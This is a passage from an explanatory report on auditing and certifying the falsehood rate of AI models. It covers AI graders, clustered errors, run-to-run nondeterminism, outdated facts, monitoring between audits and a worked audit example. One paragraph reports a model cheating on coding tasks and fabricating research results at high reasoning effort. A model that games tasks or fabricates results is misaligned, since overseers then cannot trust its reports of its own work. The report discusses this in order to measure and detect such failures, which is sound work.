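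The part in brackets measures the grader's average error. Suppose the grader flags 2.44% of 100,000 responses. In a separate random sample of 2,000, it flags 49 and people find 10 bad ones. The grader overstates the rate in that sample by 1.95 percentage points, so the estimate is 2.44% − 1.95%, or 0.49%. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

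With *N* responses in the large sample and *n* in the small one, the 95% interval is:

> estimate ± 1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N)

*V*₁ is the variance of the difference between the grader's label and the human label, and *V*₂ is the variance of the grader's labels. When *N* is very large, only the first term matters. For the example grader, *V*₁ is about 0.020, while the variance of the human labels is about 0.005. The basic method therefore makes the estimate less precise than ignoring the grader would.

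A refinement called PPI++ solves this by giving the grader a weight, λ:

> estimate = (share that people find bad) + λ × (share flagged in the large sample − share flagged in the small sample)

The auditor uses only the human labels when λ is zero and gets the basic method when λ is one. The best λ for the example grader is about 0.18. The table shows how much each human label is worth at the best λ, for an assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, a grader with 90% sensitivity, and an unlimited number of graded responses.

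| Grader's false-alarm rate | Value of each human label, compared with no grader |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 |
| 0.5% | 1.7 |
| 0.2% | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 3.8 |
| 0 | 10 |

In the experiments in "Noisy but Valid", prediction-powered methods were usually more likely to pass a good model than the paper's own test was. An ideal test that knew the grader's exact error rates was more likely to do so than either. The paper presents its test's lower pass rate as a worthwhile tradeoff because its method shows why a grader is unsuitable, which helps an auditor choose a better one.

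The standard interval again assumes that the estimate's error follows a bell curve. Suppose the grader flags 0.5% of 100,000 responses, and people check 300 of the responses and agree with the grader on all of them. The estimated variance of the difference between the grader's labels and theirs is then zero, and the standard method gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.54%. But the grader could be missing falsehoods in almost another 1% of responses without any appearing in the 300. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide versions without the bell curve assumption, and a certifier should use one of those or an exact bound.

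### How many human labels a grader can save

The table's first row is an instance of a general limit. Dorner and colleagues show that when the responses for human checking are a plain random sample, no unbiased method can make each human label worth more than:

> 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the grader's labels and the correct ones. The paper proves that ρ² is at most one half if the grader is right no more often than the model it grades. In that case, even an unlimited supply of AI labels can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

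In the example, the assistant gives a clean response 99.5% of the time, while the grader is right about 98% of the time. A more truthful assistant needs a more accurate grader. If the grader made half as many mistakes as the assistant, it could at most make each human label as informative as four labels used alone.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Their graders are now old, but the theorem depends on the grader's accuracy relative to the assistant's, so it still applies to newer graders if assistants improve equally. A grader can still do better where checking is easier than answering. For example, a grader with web search might easily outperform an assistant that answers from memory, but it would have less of an advantage over an assistant that also searches.

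*Stratified* prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's errors separately in each stratum, which helps if the grader is reliable on geography but not on tax law. Dorner and colleagues found that, for leading models, this method rarely improved on ordinary stratified sampling by more than a factor of two.

*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) introduced the *active* version, in which people check a larger share of the responses where the grader's label is most likely to be wrong. Inverse-probability weighting then corrects for the uneven sampling. Dorner and colleagues' limit doesn't apply because the sample is no longer a plain random one. In the example, about 18% of flagged responses are bad, compared with 0.05% of those the grader passed. Flagged responses make up 2.4% of the total, and giving them 30% of the human checks cuts the variance to a fifth of what a plain random sample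 of the same size would give.

The grader is therefore more useful for choosing which statements people should check than for replacing their verdicts. Like any oversampling, though, this reduces the variance more than it tightens the upper bound.

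## Repeated answers, related errors and settings

A checker who has spent half an hour researching one answer about paracetamol can check nine more answers to the same question much faster. But each of these related checks gives the auditor less information than a check on an unrelated response.

One mistake can make several claims in a response wrong, as in the example of two people with the same name. Errors can also carry over between turns in a conversation. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models hard questions, each with two follow-ups, and required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answers reappeared in later ones. Errors can even be related across users. For example, a model that has learned an outdated tax threshold may give a wrong answer to anyone whose question depends on it.

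The bound for independent draws is still valid if the auditor draws single responses at random from the log. The outdated threshold may have caused errors in thousands of responses, but each draw has the same chance of selecting one of them, regardless of the earlier draws. The bound fails when she draws responses in groups, such as whole conversations or ten answers to each question.

### The design effect

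The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how similar the results within a group are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if every answer in a group has the same result. With *m* answers per group, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

> design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the auditor checks 10 answers to each of 100 questions, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 182 independent ones. If none of the 1,000 answers is false, the upper bound on the falsehood rate is about 1.6%, compared with 0.3% if the answers were independent.

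For example, suppose that 2% of questions concern something the model has learned wrongly, and that it states the falsehood in half of its answers to them. Its true rate of false answers is 1%, and ρ is about 0.5. A random set of 100 questions has a 13% chance of including none of those questions, and repeating the others can't reveal the problem. With 1,000 independent checks, fewer than one in 20,000 audits of a model with the same true rate would find no falsehoods.

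The formula corrects the variance, so it is only approximate when the sample contains few falsehoods. For an exact bound, the auditor can pick one answer per question at random and use only those answers.

### Clustered standard errors and hierarchical models

An auditor rarely knows ρ in advance, but she can estimate the effect of grouping from her results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, a technique from the social sciences:

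> clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here *sᵢ* is the score of answer *i*, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers in the same group. If answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

Miller applied this to Anthropic models on three published tests. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others, because the design effect is the square of the ratio.

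| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives about a third as much information. Clustered standard errors, like ordinary error bars, are unreliable when falsehoods are rare, so they can't replace the exact bound in a certificate.

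Groups can also be nested, with claims inside responses, responses inside conversations and conversations inside topics. A *hierarchical model* estimates how much of the variation arises at each level. A simple version is:

> log-odds of a falsehood = overall level + topic effect + conversation effect

The model treats the topic effects as draws from one bell curve and estimates the curve's width. If a topic has few checks, the model pulls that topic's estimate towards the overall average. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*.

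*LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of Google's tutoring models, used hierarchical regressions because each expert assessed each system several times. Treating those assessments as independent would have overstated the certainty of the results. A falsehood audit has the same structure if each checker labels hundreds of responses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted models with and without partial pooling to pass-or-fail results from five tasks, and chose a pooled model by comparing how well they predicted held-out results.

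Partial pooling helps show where errors are concentrated, but it can underestimate the error rate in a bad domain. If checkers find 2 falsehoods in 50 tax answers and very few elsewhere, the estimated rate for tax will be below 4% because the method treats tax as similar to the other domains. A certificate for tax answers should use the exact bound for those answers alone.

### New questions or more answers

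Asking each question several times reduces the variation between runs but not the variation between questions. With *N* questions and *R* answers to each, the variance of the average score is:

> variance = (B + W/R) / N

*B* is the variance between questions, and *W* is the average variance between answers to the same question. More repeats shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both.

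In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both terms by giving 16 models 99 programming problems, with five runs under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Treating every run as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for judging performance on new problems. They used a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Repeats would probably help more at a higher temperature.

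They also derive the number of answers per question that gives the most precision for a given budget. In terms of ρ, it is:

> R = √[((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (extra cost of a new question / cost of another answer)]

Suppose the first answer to a question takes 30 minutes to check and each further answer takes 10, so a new question takes an extra 20 minutes. If ρ is 0.5, the formula gives 1.4 answers per question, and checking one is exactly as efficient as checking two. At the median correlation that Zhou and colleagues measured, 0.74, it gives 0.8, so the auditor should check one answer per question. Checking five would be worthwhile only if the extra time for a new question were at least 70 times the time for another answer.

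A certifier should therefore spend nearly all her budget on new questions. Collecting two or three answers to each question in a small part of the sample is enough to estimate ρ and to show the developer which falsehoods are persistent and which are occasional.

Repeats are more valuable for comparing two models or settings on the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the variation between questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that most of the remaining variation was usually between runs. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models with about 50% accuracy must reach 11 percentage points to be statistically significant in an ordinary comparison. Pairing the scores by question reduces that to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well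 reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Lowering the temperature also reduces the variation between runs, but Miller advises against it because it can change the score, so the audit may not reflect how the assistant performs in normal use. In one of his examples, a model averages 67% on a true-or-false test at its normal temperature and 75% at temperature zero, where it always gives its most probable answer.

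### Different answers at temperature zero

On a busy server, a model often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most probable next token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so changing the order of the additions can change the last digits of the total. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects that order. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

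Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies changing batch sizes as the main cause of this nondeterminism. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't help because the seed controls only the deliberate randomness in choosing tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so different wording doesn't necessarily mean a different falsehood rate.

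All 1,000 texts were identical when the software kept the order of additions fixed. This software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of the usual 26 for a job in a separate test on a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for running models on servers.

The hardware and batch size used to run a model can also change its scores, through small numerical differences. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups of 9 percentage points on a short maths contest and about 1 point on a set of 500 maths problems. With more precise 32-bit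 numbers, the variation almost disappeared on both tests. The 9-point figure partly reflects how few problems the contest contains. Short factual answers may well vary less, because these tests required long calculations in which an early change can spread.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise matters most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1. The falsehoods that appear in some runs but not others are therefore probably those where the model was close to giving a different answer.

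A falsehood audit doesn't need the assistant to be deterministic, because the certificate is about the average rate of falsehoods over the responses users receive. But checkers must judge the saved text of each response, because a developer who asks the question again and gets a correct answer hasn't shown that the first user got one.

### Search, reasoning effort and prompts

Settings that users or operators choose can change the falsehood rate much more. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, turning on web search cut the average error rate from 60% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 54% to 38% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. These rates are high partly because the questions were hard and partly because even a true claim counted as an error if its citation was wrong or didn't support it. But if turning search off doubled an ordinary assistant's rate from 0.6% to 1.2%, the assistant would deserve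 the certificate only with search on.

Search didn't help everywhere. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it on coding questions, as did GPT-5.2 on legal ones.

More reasoning also had uneven effects. The table gives the error rates on legal questions without search.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
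| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

Each figure is based on about 1,200 to 1,500 claims from only 100 conversations. If claims in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error for GPT-5.2 at medium effort is about 4.7 percentage points instead of 2.4. The apparent rise from low to medium effort could easily be chance, but the drop from no reasoning to high effort is much too large to be explained that way. *HalluWorld* (2026) also found that newer Claude models improved only a little with reasoning. On the hardest parts of one of its tests, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 19.5% to 17.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 20.0% to 17.9%.

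The system prompt can matter as well. In internal coding work, OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. It suspected that the model's persistence at the highest reasoning efforts was partly responsible, and found that such effects could be stronger when the system prompt urged the model to keep going. OpenAI did not give a falsehood rate for each prompt, so its findings are a reason to test system prompts separately but don't show how much they matter.

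Question wording is another source of variation. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates this variation from the variation between questions and between runs by testing several versions of each question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that the versions must keep the same task and answer format, or the comparison measures something other than wording.

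An apparent effect of wording can also come from the grader. Liu and colleagues gave small, older models medical questions in different writing styles. One AI grader's labels showed one of the models advising patients to seek medical care more often when their questions lacked detail. Another grader's labels for the same answers showed the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant. An auditor who samples real responses doesn't have to invent wordings, because users have already supplied them.

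### One configuration, a mix or the worst case

A certifier can deal with these differences in three ways. Suppose an assistant has eight configurations, with search on or off and four levels of reasoning effort, and a true rate of 0.5% in each. The table shows roughly how many checks it would need for an 80% chance of earning each certificate.

| What the certificate covers | Checks needed | What it leaves open |
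|---|---|---|
| One named configuration | 1,941 | The rate in the other seven |
| All eight, in the proportions people use them | 1,941 | A high rate in a rarely used configuration |
| Each of the eight separately | about 30,000 | Configurations not on the list |

Certifying one configuration suits a buyer who controls the settings, such as a hospital that always keeps search on. It could be misleading for a consumer app, because the developer might submit its slowest and most thorough setting while most users get a faster one.

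The mix of configurations is the natural choice for a consumer app, since a random sample of the logs contains each configuration in proportion to its use. But like a small domain, a rarely used configuration can have a falsehood rate well above 1% without pushing the overall rate over the limit. The certifier should also publish each configuration's share of the traffic, since the certificate applies only while those shares stay about the same.

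Certifying every configuration protects all users of the listed settings, but it requires 30,000 checks, which take 15,000 hours at half an hour each. To save work, the certifier could give the same questions to all eight configurations, use an AI grader to find the one that seems worst, and have people audit only that one. She could then certify that configuration but not the other seven, because one of them might actually be worse.

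Other companies that build products on the same model write their own system prompts and connect their own search tools, so no list can cover every product, and each one needs its own audit.

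## Facts and models that change after the audit

Andy Burnham took office as Britain's prime minister on 20 July 2026, according to Full Fact's *Andy Burnham makes incorrect claim about Robert Jenrick’s small boats record*. An assistant that named Keir Starmer as prime minister was right the day before and wrong the day after, although nobody had changed it.

After an audit, the accepted evidence can change even when the world doesn't. For example, when astronomers confirmed 128 more moons of Saturn in 2025, the accepted count became out of date, although the moons had been there all along. The assistant can also change, because its developer updates the model or its search tool starts returning different pages.

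### The same questions every day

From mid-July 2026, Full Fact put its 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks and annotated a selection of the responses. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Two of the five criteria concerned change. Timeliness covered whether an answer was current and whether it acknowledged that its information might be out of date. Consistency covered whether the chatbot gave the same answer over time.

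The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. Many of the failures described in a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, involved dates:

- On 15 September, eight weeks after Burnham took office, DeepSeek still named Starmer as prime minister.
- Several chatbots gave a weekly asylum-support rate of £8.86, which £9.95 had replaced in June 2025. Gemini and Claude sometimes presented the old rate as current.
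- Several chatbots correctly answered on some days that England had last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On other days they answered 2022.
- On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had arrived by small boat in the first half of the year. It had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316, which left the arrivals on 1 August in the figure.

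Asking the same question every day shows how long an error lasts and reveals errors that come and go. Someone who asked the football question only once, on a day when the assistant answered correctly, would have found nothing wrong. But with one answer a day, auditors can't distinguish a change in the assistant from ordinary run-to-run randomness. They would need several answers to the same question on the same day.

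The benchmark also can't measure how often these chatbots mislead their users, because Full Fact chose the questions instead of sampling them from real use. Repeating the questions for longer doesn't help much either. Ten weeks of daily answers give 1,540 per chatbot, but if answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 35.5, and the 1,540 answers are worth only 43 independent ones. Even years of answers wouldn't raise that number above 44. If the 22 questions were a random sample of real use and every answer were right, the upper bound on the falsehood rate would still be about 6.7%.

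The charity Full Fact says in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* that it will publish the results in full. Outsiders could then work out when each error began and ended.

### Tests with dated answers

*FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, an early attempt to keep a test set current. Its 600 questions include some about fast-changing facts and some with false premises, and its creators committed to updating the answers regularly. *FreshLLMs* also reports that adding Google search results to a model's prompt improved its answers significantly, and that the number and order of the results affected whether it answered correctly. An assistant's falsehood rate could therefore change when a search engine reorders its results, even if the model stays the same.

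An outdated answer key distorts scores just as a wrong one does, and it penalises the most up-to-date assistants. But if checkers overwrite the old answers, they can no longer grade last year's responses. It is better to store each answer with the dates when it was true, such as Starmer until 20 July 2026 and Burnham from then on.

The reference answer may also need to specify an exact period. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a test of answers about news in which 25% of Gemini's answers, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's contained at least one false claim. In some of the finance errors, the model gave a market date that was off by one day or confused the return since January with the return over the past twelve months. A checker with only a rough reference answer would probably miss these errors.

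Writing new questions for each round also keeps a test current, but makes the rounds harder to compare. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims then spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, compared with 35% in the August 2025 audit. They may have improved, or January's claims may have been easier to recognise as false.

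A certifier who draws a new random sample of real use for each audit doesn't have to determine why the rate of falsehoods changed. If it rises because people have started asking harder questions, users are still receiving more falsehoods, and the certificate should reflect that.

### Grading an answer by its date

The certifier should have each answer judged against what reliable public sources had established when the assistant gave it. A checker who grades July's answers in October shouldn't mark one from 19 July as wrong because it named Starmer as prime minister. An answer from June that named Burnham was false, even though he later took office.

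The same rule covers changes in the evidence. If a regulator halves a drug's maximum dose in June after a new trial, an answer from March that gave the old maximum isn't a falsehood. This holds even if the old dose was dangerous all along and harmed patients who followed the answer. If later discoveries could make a true answer false, every certificate would depend on future research, which no audit can sample. The certifier can report such cases separately.

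Checkers can apply this rule only if they know what the sources contained on the day of the response, so they should save dated copies as soon as possible afterward. The operator should also save the time of the response and the pages the assistant retrieved. These records help show whether the assistant found an outdated page or misread a current one.

No assistant can report a resignation the second it happens, so the certifier can allow a stated grace period, such as 24 hours, during which a claim that has just stopped being true doesn't count as a falsehood. That wouldn't excuse DeepSeek's answer about Starmer, the old asylum-support rate, or the capital gains tax rates, out of date since October 2024, that the British consumer group Which? got from Copilot and Google's AI Overviews.

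Even a one-day grace period is too long for some facts. Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* (2024) describes an earlier test on the EU election, in which some answers would have invalidated the vote of anyone who acted on them. The researchers traced some of the problems to outdated data. A certifier could reasonably allow no grace period for voting rules or drug recalls, and should publish the falsehood rate with and without the excused answers.

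The grace period should also be limited to claims that used to be true. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and received misinformation both before and after it had published articles about that material. A fake photo was never real, so an assistant that says it is real shouldn't get a grace period. If no reliable source had yet examined the photo, checkers should label the claim unresolved.

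The statement "In May 2025, the weekly rate was £8.86" is still true today because it gives its own date. Checkers should grade such a statement for that date, then decide whether it would mislead someone who wants the current figure. If the answer makes clear that the rate may have changed since, it shouldn't count as a material falsehood. The certifier should still publish how many answers pass this way, because a developer could otherwise avoid recorded errors by having the assistant date every claim to last year. TRT Haber reported that Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was right or out of date. They may therefore not give such warnings often.

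A reference answer may also turn out to have been wrong at the time of the audit, for example because a checker relied on a page that was already out of date. The certifier should then re-grade every response that depends on it, including those the checkers approved. Suppose an assistant passed the 1,941-check audit with 12 bad responses, and re-grading adds one more. The upper bound rises to about 1.06%, so the certifier should withdraw the certificate.

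### When a certificate expires

An audit measures the falsehood rate during the period the sample came from. Anyone who applies the certificate to later responses is assuming that the rate hasn't risen above the limit since then.

That assumption can fail even if nobody touches the assistant. Suppose a model without web search has a rate of 0.5% when the auditor samples it. Another 5% of its responses are correct but depend on facts that can change, and 3% of those facts change each month. If every outdated answer is materially false, the rate after *t* months is:

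> 0.5% + 5% × (1 − 0.97ᵗ)

It passes 1% during the fourth month. The answers of an assistant that searches the web may go out of date much more slowly, so its certificate could reasonably last longer. Either way, the certificate should have an expiry date.

The certificate should expire sooner if the assistant's configuration changes. However, requiring a full audit after every change would be impractical for a developer that edits its system prompt each week. The certifier could require one after a change to the model, the search tool or the default reasoning effort, and accept a smaller comparison after minor edits to the system prompt. That comparison should be with the version she audited, not the previous one. Ten edits that each add 0.05 percentage points would raise an assistant's rate of false statements from 0.5% to the 1% limit, although no single edit would look important.

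A developer could also update the model without telling anyone. As a condition of the certificate, the certifier can require the developer to log every change and to record the configuration that produced each response.

Outsiders have to infer an unannounced update from the model's answers. A daily set of questions like Full Fact's can help, especially if it includes some whose correct answers never change, such as the year of a battle. If the model's answers to these suddenly change by more than their usual random variation, the model or its tools have probably changed. If only the answers about current events go wrong, the assistant's information is more likely out of date. Asking the same questions with search turned off helps distinguish changes in the model from changes in its search results.

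### Small samples between audits

Between full audits, the certifier can have people check a small random sample of responses each month. Suppose 0.5% of the assistant's responses contain a falsehood, and people check 200 responses a month, which takes about 100 hours. The certifier investigates if at least 4 of the 200 contain a falsehood. If the assistant's rate hasn't changed, this happens by chance in 1.9% of months, so about one year in five will have a false alarm.

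If the rate doubles to 1%, the monthly sample has only a 14% chance of raising the alarm. The rate has to reach 2.7%, more than five times its original level, before that chance is 80%. Pooling several months in a rolling sample makes smaller rises detectable:

| Period pooled | Responses checked | Bad responses that raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 0.5% | Rate detected 80% of the time |
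|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 200 | 4 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| 3 months | 600 | 8 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 12 months | 2,400 | 20 | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The figures for longer periods assume the rate was high throughout, so a doubling could easily go unnoticed for most of a year. Checking the pooled results every month also raises the overall risk of a false alarm, unless the certifier uses an anytime-valid test.

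An alarm should lead to a full audit, not an immediate withdrawal of the certificate. If 4 of 200 responses are bad, the 95% lower bound on the rate is only about 0.7%, so the assistant may still be within the limit. A month with no bad responses in 200 isn't strong enough evidence to renew a certificate either, because the upper bound is still 1.5%, which is too high.

An AI grader is better suited to monitoring than to certification, because its false alarms largely cancel out in month-to-month comparisons. The grader in the earlier examples, with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate, flags 2.44% of responses when the true rate is 0.5% and 2.88% when it is 1%. If it labels 20,000 responses in each of two months, the comparison has about a 78% chance of detecting that rise, with a 2% risk of reporting a rise when there was none.

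A change in the share of flagged responses is a reliable sign of a change in the falsehood rate only if the grader's error rates stay the same. If an update changed the assistant's writing style and raised the grader's false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.44%, the share of flagged responses would rise as much as if the falsehood rate had doubled. People could usually tell the two cases apart by checking 100 of the flagged responses. About 31 would contain falsehoods if the falsehood rate had doubled, compared with about 16 if only the false alarms had increased.

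## A full audit worked through with numbers

Suppose a certifier audits an assistant for the example 1% certificate. The assistant, its grader and all the audit counts below are fictional, but the checking speeds and costs come from published work. The audit has five steps:

1. The developer fixes the configuration, and the certifier registers the plan.
2. She draws 20,000 responses at random from last month's logs.
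3. An AI grader labels all 20,000 and flags 400.
4. People check all 400 flagged responses and confirm a material falsehood in 80.
5. People check a random 1,000 of the 19,600 responses that the grader passed, and find no material falsehoods.

Going by the grader alone, the assistant has a falsehood rate of 2% and fails. But people rejected 320 of the grader's 400 flags, so its false-alarm rate is about 1.6%, four times the rate of confirmed falsehoods. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses AI labels to track rule-breaking posts. Its rule of thumb is to correct the measured rate once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of it, and here the false-alarm rate is four fifths of the measured rate.

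The 80 confirmed falsehoods are 0.4% of the sample, but this figure leaves out any that the grader missed. *Newborn Screening Protocols and Positive Predictive Value for Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* similarly treats the number of confirmed cases in each US state as a lower bound, because nobody followed up the babies who tested negative. The fifth step of the audit is to follow up the part of the sample that the grader did not flag.

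### From two counts to one bound

Every false response is either flagged or passed, so:

> overall rate = share of responses that are flagged and false + share that are passed and false

The certifier computes an exact upper bound for each share and adds the two. Each bound has a 2.5% risk of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most 5%. This holds even if the two errors are related. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) uses the same rule to combine five exact bounds, each with a 1% risk.

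For the flagged part, the count is 80 out of 20,000. The denominator is 20,000, not 400, because the certificate covers all responses. The exact upper bound is 0.498%.

People checked 1,000 passed responses and found no falsehoods. The upper bound on the falsehood rate among passed responses is 1 − 0.025^(1/1000), or 0.368%. Passed responses make up 98% of the sample, so they contribute at most 0.361 percentage points to the overall rate.

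> 0.498% + 0.361% ≈ 0.86%

The total is below 1%, so the assistant passes. The 98% is also an estimate, but replacing it with 100% raises the total only to 0.87%. The calculation doesn't use the grader's sensitivity. The adjusted pass mark in *Noisy but Valid* requires it, but it would be hard to estimate from these data because people found no falsehoods that the grader had missed.

### Why the passed responses decide the result

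The flagged part is well measured, with a bound only 0.1 percentage points above the estimate. The passed part adds 0.36 points to the bound even though people found no falsehoods there, because each checked response represents about 20 responses.

If people had found one falsehood among the 1,000, the bound for the passed part would have risen to 0.545% and the total to 1.04%, and the assistant would have failed. One more falsehood among the flagged responses would have added only about 0.005 percentage points.

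The result also depends on the 1,000 being a random sample. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, calculate what a set of labels establishes without that assumption by considering two extremes, one where every unchecked output is correct and one where every unchecked output is wrong. In this audit 18,600 responses are unchecked, so without random sampling the rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 93.4%.

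Checking items chosen for their difficulty would not be an adequate substitute for checking a representative sample. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 67% of an AI rater's positive verdicts were right in one set of hard items, compared with 96% in a representative sample from the same test condition, although both samples were small.

Lawyers use a similar check when one side in a lawsuit has to search its files for relevant documents. The law firm Sidley describes an *elusion test*, in which that side reviews a random sample of the documents it did not hand over. According to ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, the test is becoming the preferred way to validate a search, partly because relevant documents are often rare.

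In a US patent case over neck-worn fans, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of 590,706 such documents and found two that it should have handed over, according to the decision on FindLaw. That rate implies about 490 among all 590,706, with a 95% upper bound of about 1,550.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a party reporting only an estimate has a perverse incentive to check fewer of the discarded documents, because a smaller sample is less likely to contain a relevant document that the search missed. In one of his examples, a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 it discards. A sample of 100 discarded documents has a 5% chance of containing no relevant ones, in which case the search appears to have found every relevant document when it found only a quarter of them.

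An upper bound removes that incentive. If the certifier had checked only 500 passed responses and found no falsehoods in them, the total would have been 1.22%, and the assistant would have failed.

The plan is still poor for the developer. Suppose the grader catches 90% of falsehoods, so the true overall rate is about 0.44%, less than half the limit. Even then, a sample of 1,000 passed responses has only a 64% chance of containing no falsehoods. If the certifier instead checks 1,200, she can allow one falsehood, and the chance of passing rises to about 90%.

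She can choose that number after people have checked the flagged responses, as long as she does so before anyone checks a passed one, because the second bound is valid whatever the first count was.

She can't adjust the division of the 5% risk in the same way, because the first bound depends on it. If she had registered a split of 1% for the flagged part and 4% for the passed part, the total would have been 0.83%. With one falsehood among the passed responses, the total would have been 1.01%, and the audit would still have failed.

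### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change to the audit | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | Pass |
| One false or unresolved response among the 1,000 | 1.04% | Fail |
| Related errors, with a design effect of 1.2 | 0.94% | Pass |
| Checkers miss 10% of falsehoods | 0.95% | Pass |
| Certificate covers an extra 5% of traffic that nobody could sample | 5.8% | Fail |
| Certificate covers health questions alone | 8.0% | Fail |

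Unresolved responses count as false, so a single one among the 1,000 is enough to fail the assistant. If 1 in 1,000 passed responses is unresolvable, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one.

The real share of unresolved responses could easily be higher. Niwa and colleagues' checkers could not settle 29% of claims using the web pages they were given. The claims came from answers about online rumours, and the checkers could not look for other sources, so an ordinary audit should settle more. Many unresolved claims would also be immaterial. But it is optimistic to expect no unresolved responses in 1,000, and a certifier should plan for several.

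Errors could be related if the auditor drew whole conversations instead of single responses. With a design effect of 1.2, the 20,000 responses give as much information as about 16,700 independent ones, and the 1,000 give as much as about 830. The assistant fails the audit once the design effect reaches about 1.35, which a correlation of only 0.04 within groups of ten responses would produce.

If checkers catch 90% of falsehoods, the true rate can be as high as the bound divided by 0.9. If they catch only 85%, the assistant fails the audit. These calculations assume that checkers do equally well on flagged and passed responses, which is doubtful, because a falsehood that the grader missed may be harder for people to notice too. If checkers catch 90% of the falsehoods among flagged responses but only 75% among passed ones, the bound is 1.03%.

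A design effect of 1.2 or a 10% miss rate is harmless alone, but together they raise the bound to about 1.05%.

*Traffic outside the frame.* If the audit's sample came from only 95% of the traffic, the certifier has no evidence about the other 5%. In the worst case, every response there is false, which gives the 5.8% in the table. The overall rate stays below 1% only if the rate in the missing traffic is below 3.7%, which may well be true but can't be established from these data.

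*Health questions.* If health questions make up 5% of the traffic and resemble the rest, the sample contains 1,000 health responses. The grader flagged 20 of them, and people confirmed 4 of those as false. About 50 of the 1,000 randomly checked responses were about health. The upper bound for the flagged part alone is 1.02%, which is over the limit. The 50 random checks found no falsehoods, but so few checks are still consistent with a further 7%.

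The certifier could get a looser guarantee with fairly little extra work. If people checked another 131 of the passed health responses and found no falsehoods, the bound for health would fall just below 3%. A 1% limit would also require giving the grader a larger sample of health responses.

### Hours and cost

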